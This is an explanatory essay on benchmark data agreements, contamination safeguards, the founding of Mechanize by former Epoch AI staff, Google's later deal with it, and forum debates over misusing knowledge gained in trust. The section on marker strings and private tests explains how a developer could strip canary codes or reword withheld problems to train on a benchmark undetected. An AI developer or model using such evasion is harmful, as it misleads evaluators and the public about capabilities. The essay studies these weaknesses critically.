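The health rule requires recipients to report any forbidden use they become aware of, but it doesn't require an audit clause, which would let the hospital inspect their systems. NIH's *Data Use Certification Core Elements* (2008), an early version of its terms, required annual progress reports. Both arrangements depend heavily on recipients' honesty. To check a promise not to train on a benchmark, an independent auditor would have to search the developer's training data and experiment records. Developers would resist this because those records are among their most valuable secrets. Even a willing developer might miss a reworded benchmark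 problem.

The agreement should also say how long the permission lasts and what happens to the data when it ends. The health rule doesn't require an end date or the return or destruction of the data, so the parties have to add these terms. Under NIH's 2008 terms, researchers had to destroy every copy when their approval expired. NIH has also recalled data early. After finding that human genetic sequences could be worked out from microbe data it had put in an open archive, it asked 35 approved users who had downloaded the data to destroy their copies, and confirmed that they had, according to an NIH list of incidents (2018). A recall like this works poorly once a company has trained a model on the data, because deleting the files does not change the model. An AI agreement therefore has to forbid training from the start, as well as require deletion at the end.

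The remedy clause specifies what happens after a breach. A hospital that knows a recipient keeps violating a limited-data-set agreement must take reasonable steps to stop it. If those fail, the hospital must stop sharing the data and report the problem to the US health secretary. NIH can revoke a researcher's access. That is a serious threat to a university that needs NIH's data for other projects, but it would hardly deter a founder who already has a copy and doesn't expect to request data again. A benchmark's owner might therefore want the contract to include damages, perhaps based on the cost of writing new problems.

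Most agreements deal with a change of employer indirectly, by naming the institution as well as the person. Under NIH's 2008 terms, researchers had to report a lead researcher's move to another institution and, if NIH asked, submit a new request and certification. The new institution would then have to take on the obligations, and NIH would have a chance to refuse. The health rule has no clause about job changes, but an agreement must establish who may use the data and can limit that permission to people who work for the recipient.

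If Ruth's nonprofit had used terms like NIH's for its 150 withheld tasks, her permission to use the tasks would end on the day she resigned. Her new company would have to apply for its own permission, and the nonprofit could refuse, because selling training tasks is not why it keeps the withheld ones.

### Data that anyone may use

Most of these clauses have little effect if the owner publishes the data under an open licence. According to Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024), anyone who gives credit can use, distribute and reproduce Epoch's own data under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. Benchmark questions and answers remain the property of their creators, so the licence doesn't cover FrontierMath's private problems.

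The current version of the licence, summarised in Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International*, allows people to copy and adapt the material for any purpose, including a commercial one. The owner cannot withdraw this permission from anyone who follows the terms. Anyone who shares the material may not add legal terms or technical locks that stop others from doing what the licence allows.

A former Epoch employee can therefore, like anyone else, use its published figures to plan a company that sells training tasks. Epoch could not change that by calling her use a betrayal or announcing that the data were only for research. It could object if she failed to give credit or used unpublished material. Her time at Epoch may still give her an advantage, because she probably saw some of the figures early and knows which are least reliable.

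A forecasting group could choose stricter terms, such as a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use. But that might also put off analysts at companies and writers at commercial newspapers, whom a group that wants to inform the public is trying to reach. It also would not protect the facts themselves, because copyright generally covers how someone has written or arranged them. Anyone may learn a trend from a published chart and act on it.

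After the FrontierMath dispute, one participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a forum for mathematicians who write computer-checked proofs, proposed open benchmarks without NDAs or non-competes. Contributors would know from the start that every company could see their work, and no sponsor would have an advantage over its rivals. But any company could then train on the test, which would make a high score weaker evidence of mathematical ability.

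### Marker strings, private tests and no-retention terms

Benchmark makers can add some technical protection by putting a canary string in every file of a test. This is a long random code that would appear nowhere else by chance. Suppose the code has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, and a tester gives a model the first 16 and asks for the rest. The model has about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing them, so if it answers correctly, its developer almost certainly trained it on a document that contained the code. An honest developer can also search its training data for the code and remove any files that contain it.

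A developer that wants to cheat can delete the marker code and keep the problems. People who copy problems onto other websites often omit the code, and a model may train on a file without memorising the code. A model's failure to reproduce the code therefore does not prove that its training data excluded the problems. A model that does reproduce the code may have learned it from an article about the benchmark. The test also cannot detect new problems that a former employee writes in the style of the old ones, because they would not contain the code.

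A mistake in an answer key can help show whether models have memorized the answers. Epoch AI misstated one of FrontierMath's public sample problems, so the official answer didn't fit the question as written. Epoch later found that several models had been giving the right answer to the misstated question, which suggests that they had worked it out. A model that recited the official answer would have been marked correct, even though that answer was wrong for the question as written.

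Private test sets make cheating harder, but a company usually runs its model on its own computers, so testing the model sends the company the questions. After technical trouble with OpenAI's API, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, entering even the withheld Tier 4 problems, though not their answers.

In 2026 Epoch tested Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents for mathematical research, on Tier 4. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers did not look at the problems or the system's workspaces during the test. This procedure keeps the problems from the developers as long as the developers keep their word not to look.

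Epoch could test the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 without sending the problems to DeepSeek, because other companies can run the model on their own machines. It used Fireworks, an independent host, but Fireworks had so many technical failures that Epoch tested the model on a random sample of only 100 problems.

Keeping a problem private also doesn't guarantee that its solution is new. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the paper.

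Under no-retention terms, a company promises not to store the questions that customers send to its model or the answers it returns. One person in the LessWrong discussion believed that OpenAI offered such terms and would log nothing or only the legal minimum. Another thought that bad publicity, unease among staff and internal privacy rules made it unlikely that OpenAI would pull FrontierMath questions out of its logs, but put the odds against it at only about two to one or better. Customers can't see whether a company has deleted their data. To be sure their data isn't kept, they would have to run the model on computers they control. The developer of a closed model has a good reason to refuse this, because it would have to hand over the model.

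## Three Epoch AI staff found Mechanize, April 2025

Three months after admitting Epoch's mistake over the funding of FrontierMath, Tamay Besiroglu announced that he was starting a company, Mechanize, with two Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. They planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI developers could use to teach models to do people's jobs. Their goal was "the full automation of the economy", as soon as possible. Many readers of Epoch's forecasts had assumed that their writers were worried about AI, and some critics called the founders traitors.

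### What Epoch was

Seven people, including Besiroglu, announced Epoch in 2022 on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. The forum serves a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of whom worry about AI. Jaime Sevilla directed the group, and Besiroglu was associate director by the time he left. The founders wanted to work out when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They thought grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers needed the answer to plan well. They had already published data on the computing power used to train more than 100 models.

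Epoch had close ties to people who feared AI. Open Philanthropy funded it, and Tom Davidson, a researcher there, advised it. Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement, received and managed Epoch's money as its fiscal sponsor. In February 2023 Epoch asked forum readers for donations to cover its work until September 2025, and it was still advertising jobs on the forum in December 2024.

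None of this amounts to a promise to make AI safer. The 2022 announcement offered data and forecasts. One person sympathetic to the critics looked at the later fundraising and job posts and found no specific mention of the AI safety community. He still thought readers could reasonably expect a group that asked them for money and staff to partly share their views unless it said otherwise.

Epoch's founders had considered from the start whether their work might speed up AI capabilities. In a comment on the 2022 announcement, a reader worried that the work might excite people about building bigger models, and noted that The Economist had used it in an article headed "The blessings of scale". Someone from Epoch replied that the group had at least three times dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. But the commenter from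 Epoch also thought AI safety researchers had become too secretive, and doubted that talk about scaling would make big companies invest much more, since they already had huge incentives. MIRI took a much stricter view, and people there had discouraged Jessica Taylor from publishing a forecast at all.

During the dispute over Mechanize, Sevilla said that he had co-founded Epoch to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had "become more skeptical of AI Risk" as he learned more. On balance, he wanted AI to develop faster. He was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but he worried that a few people might gain too much power or that humans might gradually lose their influence. He stressed that these were his own views and that his staff's views varied.

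It is unclear how early an outsider could have known this. One person argued that Mechanize should surprise nobody because Sevilla had been so open, then noticed that Sevilla had written the post in question that same day. The clearest earlier statement this person could find was a January 2025 tweet in which Sevilla called slowing down AI a mistake, so a donor who gave in 2023 would have had little evidence of his views. Sevilla says he tried to be transparent but changed his mind often and found it time-consuming to announce every change.

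Sevilla's position also depended on how much weight he gave to people alive today. He wrote that some of his older relatives might be much better off if AI-driven growth came in 10 years instead of 20. He also said he would refuse to wait 100 years even if waiting cut the risk that AI turns out badly from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He did not think anyone faced that choice. A person who gave more weight to future generations could accept all of Epoch's data, and even Sevilla's estimate of the risk, and still want much slower AI progress than he did.

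It had been easier to tell what the founders of Mechanize thought about AI risk. Barnett and Erdil had debated the future of AI on a long podcast, and one listener thought that by the end they were close to laughing at the usual arguments for AI risk. Several people who disliked the company agreed that its founders had long doubted those arguments.

### The launch

Mechanize said in its announcement that current models were unreliable, struggled with long documents and could not carry out long plans "without going off the rails". It planned to build simulated versions of real jobs, in which models could learn the missing abilities through reinforcement learning. Barnett described the company as a bet that most of AI's value would come from broadly automating ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase associated with Amodei's hopes for AI that does brilliant science.

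The founders measured their market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes these figures from the company's website, which called the market "absurdly large". The founders said openly that they wanted to make AI more capable, so there was no need to argue about whether Mechanize was doing safety or capabilities work, as people still do about reinforcement learning from human feedback.

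Barnett had already left Epoch when Mechanize launched in mid-April, but Besiroglu and Erdil stayed for "another month or so", as Erdil wrote on X. During those weeks, two founders of a company that planned to sell training data to AI developers also worked for a nonprofit that published tests of those developers' models. Conflict-of-interest rules exist to deal with this kind of overlap, although nobody has shown that either man took advantage of it. Epoch later said that Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize, so a fourth person evidently went with the three founders.

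Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu on X that his plan was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI" and called him a traitor. In its report on the criticism, Fortune made much the same assumption about Epoch as Besiroglu's critics, describing it as an "AI governance institution" and an industry watchdog. Epoch has never claimed to be either, and it makes no policy recommendations.

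Besiroglu also responded to concerns about jobs. He told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would become more valuable in "complementary roles that AI cannot perform". This seems inconsistent with the company's goal, since an AI that could do every job would leave no such roles. His second answer was that people also receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare. One critic on the forum replied that people's work is a large part of what protects their property. Someone who needs your labour has a reason to trade with you, but if your labour is worthless and your land is valuable, they may gain more by taking the land. Besiroglu's second answer therefore depends on governments, or the AI systems themselves, continuing to respect people's property when their labour is no longer needed.

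### The accusations and Barnett's replies

Critics accused the founders of several things, often in the same sentence. Barnett, whom someone had called a "sellout" and a traitor, gave the fullest reply.

| Accusation | Barnett's reply |
|---|---|
| The founders took money meant for slowing AI down and used it to speed AI up. | He never redirected money that donors had earmarked for slowing AI. Mechanize is a new company with separate funding, and none of the philanthropic money he received went into it. |
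| Donors who wanted safe AI paid for the founders' earlier work, so the founders owed them some loyalty. | As far as he knew, the grant that supported him had no term about slowing AI. In any case, employees do not owe past funders permanent agreement. |
| Mechanize would build on benchmarks and other assets from Epoch. | The company did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous roles "in any substantial capacity". |
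| The founders were turning what they had learned at Epoch to the opposite purpose. | His denial covered benchmarks, datasets and tools. It did not mention knowledge or insight. |

The first accusation is the most serious and has the least support. Barnett's denial was specific, and nobody offered evidence against it. Even one of his more persistent critics thought the accusation misdescribed the donors, because Open Philanthropy might have wanted only to understand how fast AI was improving without accidentally speeding it up, rather than to slow it down. In that case, Mechanize would be unwelcome to Open Philanthropy but not a misuse of its money.

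Barnett was more careful about the grant's terms, saying only that he knew of none about slowing AI. The grant agreement would show whether there were any, but neither side produced it. Separate funding also doesn't resolve the second complaint, because a company can benefit from grants without receiving any of the money. Grants had helped to pay the founders' salaries while they built the skills and reputations that made investors take them seriously. Whether the founders therefore owe the donors anything is a moral question.

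Barnett's denial about benchmarks led to the longest argument. The critic had a weak impression that Mechanize might use Epoch's work and welcomed the denial, but complained that the word "meaningfully" gave Barnett a lot of leeway. If a Mechanize engineer studied an old Epoch prototype, copied its structure for ten early tasks and later rewrote all ten, Barnett and the critic could honestly disagree about whether the company had made meaningful use of Epoch's work.

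The question was reasonable because some of Epoch's work was close to what Mechanize planned to sell. Besides FrontierMath, Epoch had run pilots of benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). These pilots were much closer to Mechanize's business than FrontierMath, which would have been an odd starting point because it tests mathematics and OpenAI owned the original problems. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

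Barnett thought he had denied the charge firmly and resented having to keep denying it. He compared treating an unsupported accusation as credible to the behaviour of a cult, though he later regretted the phrase. The critic answered that many people in the movement, himself included, had been too quick to believe OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried, and that asking what a statement meant was a sensible precaution. Barnett was right that his accusers had to supply the evidence, but he could have removed most of the doubt by listing the Epoch projects Mechanize would leave alone.

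None of the company's critics on the forum identified a file the founders had copied, a dataset they had reused or a signed promise they had broken. One accuser revised an earlier comment after another critic asked for more precision. Barnett's reply didn't cover the fourth accusation, about knowledge, and no search of the company's files could confirm or refute it. Some critics thought that using such knowledge for profit broke a norm even if the founders had copied nothing.

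An X user whom Dyos quoted said the launch seemed like "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research was feeding directly into the development of the most advanced models. The launch is weak evidence for that, because it shows what three people wanted to do next but gives little information about who had used their earlier work. OpenAI's purchase of FrontierMath is better evidence, as is Epoch's admission, a few weeks after the launch, that many of its projects "may help advance the state of the art".

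### Epoch wishes the founders luck

Epoch reposted the announcement of Mechanize and wished its departing colleagues good luck. The person who first raised the matter on the EA Forum saw this as tacit endorsement. Epoch may just have been polite to a co-founder, but a group that thought its former staff were about to do serious harm would be unlikely to wish them luck.

In June 2025, Sevilla formally stated that Epoch AI was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would benefit society. Epoch said that both its staff and the wider AI community disagreed on the question. It would take on work that sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as the main purpose was to help the public understand AI. Its clients included Google and the British government. Readers of the 2022 announcement might have guessed at this neutrality, but the 2025 statement made it explicit to future donors.

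Epoch also denied being "a company incubator". Sevilla pointed out that former staff had gone in opposite directions. Marius Hobbhahn, another of the seven founders, had left to set up Apollo Research, the safety group that Beren Millidge helped to found before he went to Zyphra. Sevilla was glad to employ people with different beliefs as long as their aims fitted Epoch's mission, and thought it natural for them to leave when they no longer did. Apollo's example supports his claim that Epoch did not select staff for one view of AI. It is unlikely to reassure anyone who thinks Mechanize increases the danger, because one former colleague's safety research doesn't offset another's work on capabilities.

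Sevilla wrote that if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, Epoch might negotiate a deal "at a fair price". This partly answers Habryka's question, though Epoch did not say whether it had made any such deal with Mechanize. Epoch saw the risk as a company getting its work too cheaply, but the critics would object even to a fair price, because safety-minded donors had paid for the work and Epoch would be selling it to a company that wanted to speed AI up.

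Sevilla stayed at Epoch. When someone wrongly suggested he was moving to Mechanize, he replied that he had turned down opportunities at major AI companies because he thought his work at Epoch did more good.

### The turn to software engineering

Mechanize launched with a promise to automate every kind of work, beginning with office jobs, but soon narrowed its focus to software. The company says it builds RL environments and sells them to "the leading AI labs", which it doesn't name. It doesn't train models and has no plans for a consumer product. Its long-term goal is still to automate all valuable work.

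Mechanize's engineers spend most of their time making tasks. The company tells job applicants that a task is like a take-home test for a human programmer. The model might have to add a feature, reorganise a large body of code or find a bug, with plenty of time and space to build a complicated solution. Ruth, the invented evaluator, would find almost all of this work familiar.

Critics on the EA Forum thought the new focus made the company more dangerous. Programmers at AI companies write the software that produces the next generation of AI, so a model that can replace them could also speed up the development of its successors. Some people expect this to lead to a "software singularity", in which each generation of AI improves the next faster and faster.

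Barnett replied that he thought a software singularity unlikely, and that software engineering mattered mainly because it makes up a large and growing share of office wages. If programmers earned a tenth of those wages, for example, automating their work would bring very roughly a tenth of the benefit of automating every office job. He said he would probably support the work even if he expected a singularity, because faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictable long-term harms big enough to outweigh them. Unlike many of their critics, he and Sevilla gave great weight to people who are already alive.

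One critic asked whether Barnett thought a singularity unlikely enough to "bet the house on it". He also could not see why anyone would speed up a technology that was already moving so fast. If the founders feared that progress would stall, they could have waited until it did. Another person suggested that they did not wait because they wanted to cash in on the boom. A third called this unfair to Barnett, who had given quite different reasons, but doubted that founding Mechanize was the best way to help the world even if the founders' assumptions were right. Money may well have influenced the founders, as it does most people who start companies, but they had publicly held these opinions long before they had a company that could profit from them.

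The change of focus also weakened one early defence of the company. An investor in Mechanize had written on the forum that he was far more worried about "geniuses in a data center" than about AI that was merely useful in the economy. Someone later asked whether he still felt that way, given that RL environments would also help produce those geniuses. The point is fair for programming in particular because, unlike a model that learns to handle restaurant bookings, one that learns to manage a large codebase is useful to the company that trained it.

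Mechanize has continued to publish arguments and tests. Its chief technology officer has argued that AI is held back because people are still better at routine tasks, adapting and coping with disruptions, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. This fits Barnett's original bet, since it implies that the big gains will come from fixing ordinary weaknesses. In May 2026 the company released GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, so that a computer can run the old console's games. Epoch could have published a similar test for similar reasons. Mechanize said that existing public tests sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated what models could do on large projects, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report.

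### Investors and Google

The company's backers include Nat Friedman, former head of the code-hosting site GitHub; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; and Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu on his podcast. The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle also lists Daniel Gross, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. According to Distill Intelligence, that valuation includes the new money, so the investors bought less than 2% of the company.

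In early August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Mechanize had about 35 staff at the time (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*), so the deal would come to about $43 million per employee. Google would pay for a non-exclusive licence to the technology and hire some of the experts in evaluating and developing models, but would not buy the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Many people in the industry thought Google's coding agents were worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Google wanted to catch up.

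Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu had been working at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had followed him. They were to work mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's first general training and its final adjustments. Such a deal lets a large company get a startup's people and technology without the review by competition authorities that a full takeover would face. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the earlier talks, and Google may have paid a different amount. It is also unclear whether Barnett and Erdil went to Google, because 新浪网 reports that Mechanize lost its founding team but names only Besiroglu among the founders.

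Sixteen months after Mechanize launched in April 2025, one of the world's largest AI developers discussed paying three times the company's spring valuation for its technology and staff. At the launch, one person on the EA Forum had asked why anyone was worried, since startups with enormous ambitions appear all the time and usually fail. He gave the example of Vicarious, an AI company that had once made similarly large claims. His guess was reasonable at the time, but the talks make it look wrong.

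The price doesn't show how much Mechanize has sped up AI progress. Other companies sell RL environments and developers build their own, so Google and Mechanize's earlier customers might have found most of what they needed elsewhere. Measuring the difference would require knowing which models trained on Mechanize's tasks and how those models would have performed without them, which only the developers could find out.

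The deal gives some idea of what a former evaluator's skill can be worth. Google sought the company's people as well as its technology, and 新浪网 includes Besiroglu's experience testing models at Epoch in what he brought with him. Outsiders can't tell how much of the money was for that experience and how much was for work he and his colleagues had done since. Mechanize has continued under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. Under the terms Google discussed in August, Mechanize would keep ownership of its technology and could still sell to Google's rivals.

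## The dispute over knowledge gained in trust, 2025

Barnett had denied that Mechanize would rely on Epoch's benchmarks, datasets or tools, but some of his critics cared more about what he and his co-founders had learned at Epoch. It had paid them to study what makes AI improve, and they had then started a company to speed up that improvement. In April 2025, people on the EA Forum and LessWrong began to argue about whether a norm should limit how people use such knowledge after leaving a forecasting group, even if they take no files with them.

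### A shared good

Chris Leong, a long-standing member of the EA Forum, made the fullest case for such a norm. In *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, a page of short posts he began in 2019, he called the three departures "a massive burning of the commons". The commons here was trust, which many people share and any of them can spoil. He thought it valuable that people could talk freely to forecasters, and that forecasting groups could hire people who worried less about AI, because a range of views counters bias. He thought both depended on staff not using what they learned to "cash in on the AI boom".

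An example with invented numbers illustrates how the damage could happen. Suppose an alignment researcher has noticed that a certain training method works much better than published results suggest. Telling a forecaster would improve public forecasts, which she values at 10 units, but if the forecaster used the hint to speed up AI, she would count the harm as 200 units. If the probability of misuse is p, her expected gain from talking is 10 − 200p, so she talks only if p is below 5%.

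Suppose she first puts the risk at 2%, which makes the conversation worth 6 units. Then she reads that three people have left one forecasting group to found a capabilities venture, and raises her estimate to 8%. The conversation now looks worth minus 6, so she keeps quiet. If the remaining forecasters are exactly as trustworthy as before, the real risk is still 2%, so her silence avoids an expected harm of 4 units but gives up a benefit of 10, a net loss of 6. Thirty sources who react the same way lose 180 units in total. The founders bear none of this loss, which is why the comparison with a commons fits.

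If the hint is likely to spread through the whole office, she has to be stricter. With 20 colleagues who might each misuse it independently, each must have less than about a 0.26% chance (one in 390) of doing so to keep the chance of any misuse under 5%.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 200, which is the source's own guess about how much harm a hint can do. A source who puts the harm at 20 will talk to anyone less than 50% likely to misuse what she says. A source who welcomes faster AI sees no harm in talking. The estimate should also include only the harm that the hint adds. If the forecaster would have founded the same company anyway, telling him did very little harm.

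Nobody in the discussion named a source who had stopped talking to Epoch. In February 2026 Leong still called Epoch his "go-to-source in many cases", though he trusted it less and wanted funders to back a rival that people could trust with sensitive insights about where AI is heading. Reading Epoch's publications requires much less trust than confiding in its staff, so his continued use of them is only weak evidence that people still share knowledge in trust. An Epoch employee replied that seven other groups, including METR and the AI Futures Project, already did overlapping work, and that more would be welcome. A source who no longer trusts one group can therefore try another, as long as she thinks its staff are less likely to leave for industry.

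Leong also thought that people keep the skills and standing they gain from a job, so an employer should ask whether it wants to empower a candidate as well as whether the candidate can do the work. He expected funders to ask the same about whole organisations. In his view, Epoch's research was very good, but a funder worried about AI would now have to weigh that against the chance of training the founders of another capabilities venture. Staff who stayed would then find it harder to raise money because of what their former colleagues had done.

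Replying to him, Derek Shiller pointed out that optimists about AI can easily find lucrative work that depends on their remaining optimistic. This can distort the views of honest people, even if they leak nothing. Grants for safety research also reward worry, but far less generously. A forecaster who becomes more frightened of AI can't expect an offer like the $1.5 billion Google was willing to discuss for a company founded by three optimists.

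### Hiring and the risk of a bubble

A member of Epoch's staff replied that Leong's attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The staff member argued that people will naturally use what they learn however they think best, and that a safety community that listened only to forecasts by its own advocates would be badly informed. Another critic of the proposed norm noted that one of Mechanize's founders expected AGI to take 30 to 40 years. A group that hired only people who expected AGI soon would have turned him away, and its forecasts would mostly have reflected what it already believed when hiring.

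This is a strong objection to screening by belief, but Leong hadn't quite proposed that. In a footnote to his post, he wrote that he might want to empower someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible even if her views were the opposite of his. In reply, a commenter called Jason suggested looking at motives, since someone strongly attracted to money is more likely to defect, and someone who lacks self-awareness can more easily talk herself into what she secretly wants.

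The objection also leaves out some combinations of beliefs. Some people expect AGI late and still consider it very dangerous. One commenter thought the risk of an existential catastrophe might be only about one in 1,000, but considered even that too high to justify hurrying. A forecasting group could hire people with such views and have constant disagreement about dates and probabilities without employing anyone who wanted to speed up AI.

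The objector still disagreed, arguing that people will found companies anyway if the norm is weak, and that independent-minded people won't apply if it is strong. Suppose that of 100 good candidates, half think AI is dangerous and half don't. A strict norm about later jobs deters 10% of the worried candidates, who didn't want to build AI anyway, and 60% of the others. That leaves 45 worried candidates and 20 unworried ones, so the unworried share falls from 50% to 31% even though the group never asked anyone's opinion. So screening for conduct, though better than screening for belief, still makes the group less varied, and the effect grows with the length and breadth of the restriction.

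Another commenter thought Epoch's mistake was its choice of projects rather than its hiring. In this commenter's view, Epoch should have avoided work likely to do more harm than good, such as tests of how well AI can operate a computer, and shouldn't have given Besiroglu enough authority to start such work. The commenter was only guessing that he had started it. Besiroglu had also been associate director from the beginning, so Epoch never had to decide whether to promote him. Another participant doubted that any group could permanently keep a competent employee out of leadership without explaining why.

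A group that chooses its projects carefully can avoid producing insights that departing staff could take with them. But a forecasting group exists to find out how fast AI is improving and why, and much of what it finds will be useful to developers. Epoch had already dropped some projects for this reason, and it can't drop the rest and still do forecasting.

### Policing what people know

One participant on LessWrong doubted that any norm could control the use of knowledge, because people can't choose to stop using what they know and nobody else can detect subtle use. The participant thought that patents and non-compete clauses, which try to get round this problem, "work a little, for a little". Ruth, the invented evaluator, couldn't ignore her three years of experience with tests when writing a training task, even if she wanted to.

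Others replied that many professions restrict the use of knowledge, and that codes of conduct often begin when someone does something that colleagues then decide to discourage. They had a point, since a norm can influence people even when nobody polices it. Most doctors don't gossip about their patients, for example, though patients seldom find out when one does. But a doctor can easily tell when she is about to reveal a patient's illness, while a founder may not know which old conversation led him to pick one idea over another.

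American lawyers deal with the problem of proof without trying to observe whether a lawyer uses a former client's secrets. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.9 Duties to Former Clients*, a former client who objects to a lawyer's new case doesn't have to reveal the secret the lawyer supposedly knows. A court can infer what she knows from the services she provided. If she had general access to a firm's files and regularly discussed its clients, the court should infer that she knew about all of them. If she saw the files of only a few clients, it should infer that she knew only about those, unless evidence shows otherwise.

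By that reasoning, Besiroglu would count as knowing nearly everything Epoch knew, while a junior analyst would count as knowing only her own projects. The lawyers' rule keeps anyone who counts as knowing a secret off the case, whether or not they would have used it. A similar rule for forecasters would have to bar certain work, rather than the use of certain knowledge. It would also need someone to enforce it, as a court does when it disqualifies a lawyer, because the people on the two forums could only disapprove.

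### The people who warned about OpenAI

Another objector asked about former OpenAI employees who had left over safety concerns and then used information and experience gained at the company against its wishes. If it is wrong to use what you learn against the interests of those who taught you, then these employees also did something wrong, which few people who fear AI would accept.

A case from OpenAI shows how an employer might use such a duty. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the company's main official reason for firing Leopold Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. He had removed the confidential parts first. The only line OpenAI cited mentioned planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which was already part of his team's public mission. An employer that can call this a breach of confidentiality could treat almost any unwelcome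 remark as disloyal.

The obvious answer is to make an exception for preventing serious harm. American rules commonly let lawyers reveal a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. The Arkansas Supreme Court published a proposal that would have let them do so to prevent any future crime, but the court modified it. A similar exception would allow someone who believes that OpenAI is endangering the public to say so.

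But Barnett could claim the same exception. He thinks that faster AI will bring medical benefits to people alive today, so he believes delay means more deaths. The exception would then allow anything that someone sincerely thought beneficial. It should cover only warnings to those who can act on them, such as regulators or the public, so that it stays neutral between people who fear AI and people who welcome it. Those who receive a warning can check it and reject it, but they have no such choice when a founder uses what they were told in confidence to build a product.

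This distinction exempts whistleblowers but not Anthropic's founders, who used what they had learned at OpenAI to build a competitor. If there is a general duty not to act against those who informed you, they violated it at least as clearly as Mechanize's founders did. Some critics condemn both groups of founders. Anyone who thinks Anthropic was right to form but that Mechanize betrayed a trust needs a different explanation.

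The duty would also conflict with a principle that one writer in the same circle has proposed for any healthy profession: people who leave an employer should feel comfortable talking openly about working there. OpenAI's exit agreements had caused outrage a year earlier because they prevented this.

### Faster AI or broken trust

The objector who raised the OpenAI example kept asking what the founders had misused. The critic who had started the discussion on LessWrong eventually replied that, in his view, they were "recklessly accelerating AI". The objector thought the critic should have said so at the start. If the real wrong was acceleration, the objector argued, talk of broken trust only confused matters and might lead people to adopt norms that wouldn't slow AI. The critic maintained that thinking about trust helped to explain the effects.

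Two hypothetical cases help to separate the complaint about trust from the complaint about accelerating AI. If Mechanize's founders had never worked at Epoch, people who fear AI would have disliked the company just as much, but nobody would have talked about trust. In the second case, an engineer at an AI company tells a forecaster in confidence about an unreleased model, and the forecaster uses the information to help a campaign for a pause. By the shared-good argument, this is just as bad as what critics accuse Mechanize of, because engineers will stop talking to forecasters. A critic of Mechanize who would applaud the forecaster is therefore objecting to acceleration rather than to the misuse of trust.

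In a later LessWrong argument about whether unhappy OpenAI employees should deliberately work badly, one participant distinguished benevolence, or trying to do good to people, from trustworthiness, or keeping commitments and dealing fairly even with people you don't much care about. An employee who thinks her company is harmful can show both by resigning, but she stops being trustworthy if she stays and sabotages its work. On this view, the founders of Mechanize were right to leave openly once they wanted to do something else, although two of them stayed at Epoch for some weeks after the launch. Whether founding the company was benevolent depends almost entirely on whether faster AI is good.

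The shared-good argument still has some force once these are separated. The source in the example keeps quiet because she fears acceleration, and her silence makes forecasts worse for everyone, including people who think her fear is silly. A forecaster who wants AI to go faster therefore has a reason to maintain her trust by keeping what she tells him confidential and being honest about his own plans, but he doesn't have to share her opinion of AI.

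### Specific secrets and general loyalty

One participant in the discussion distinguished two norms that the critics had treated as one. The first limits the disclosure of specific facts, as when a doctor may not reveal a patient's medical information except as the patient's care requires. The second would forbid anyone to use information against the interests of the person who provided it. The participant thought this second norm would be hard to understand and enforce, burdensome to follow, and possibly harmful to the critics' own aims.

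Leong's side had compared forecasters with doctors, lawyers and psychologists, while admitting that the analogy was imperfect. All three professions depend on people talking freely. But a doctor's duty of confidentiality covers the patient and her records. The doctor may use what he learns about disease from treating her to help his next patient, or in a job at a drug company. This would not breach confidentiality, even if his former patients disapproved of the drug company.

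Lawyers owe more than this. They must avoid using a client's secrets as well as revealing them, and in some cases they may not change sides. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*, an older American code forbade the disclosure or use of client information only if it would put the client at a disadvantage. Newer model rules protect all information relating to a lawyer's work for a client, even if it is generally known. For former clients, Minnesota's rule lets the lawyer use information once it has become generally known. A forecaster could adopt rules like Minnesota's with only small changes:

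| What Minnesota expects of a lawyer | What a similar rule would mean for a forecaster |
|---|---|
| She may not use a former client's information to the client's disadvantage until it is generally known. | She may not use what a source told her in confidence to the source's disadvantage until it is public. |
| Without written consent, she may not oppose a former client in the same matter or a substantially related one. | Without her old group's consent, she may not build a product out of a project she worked on there. |
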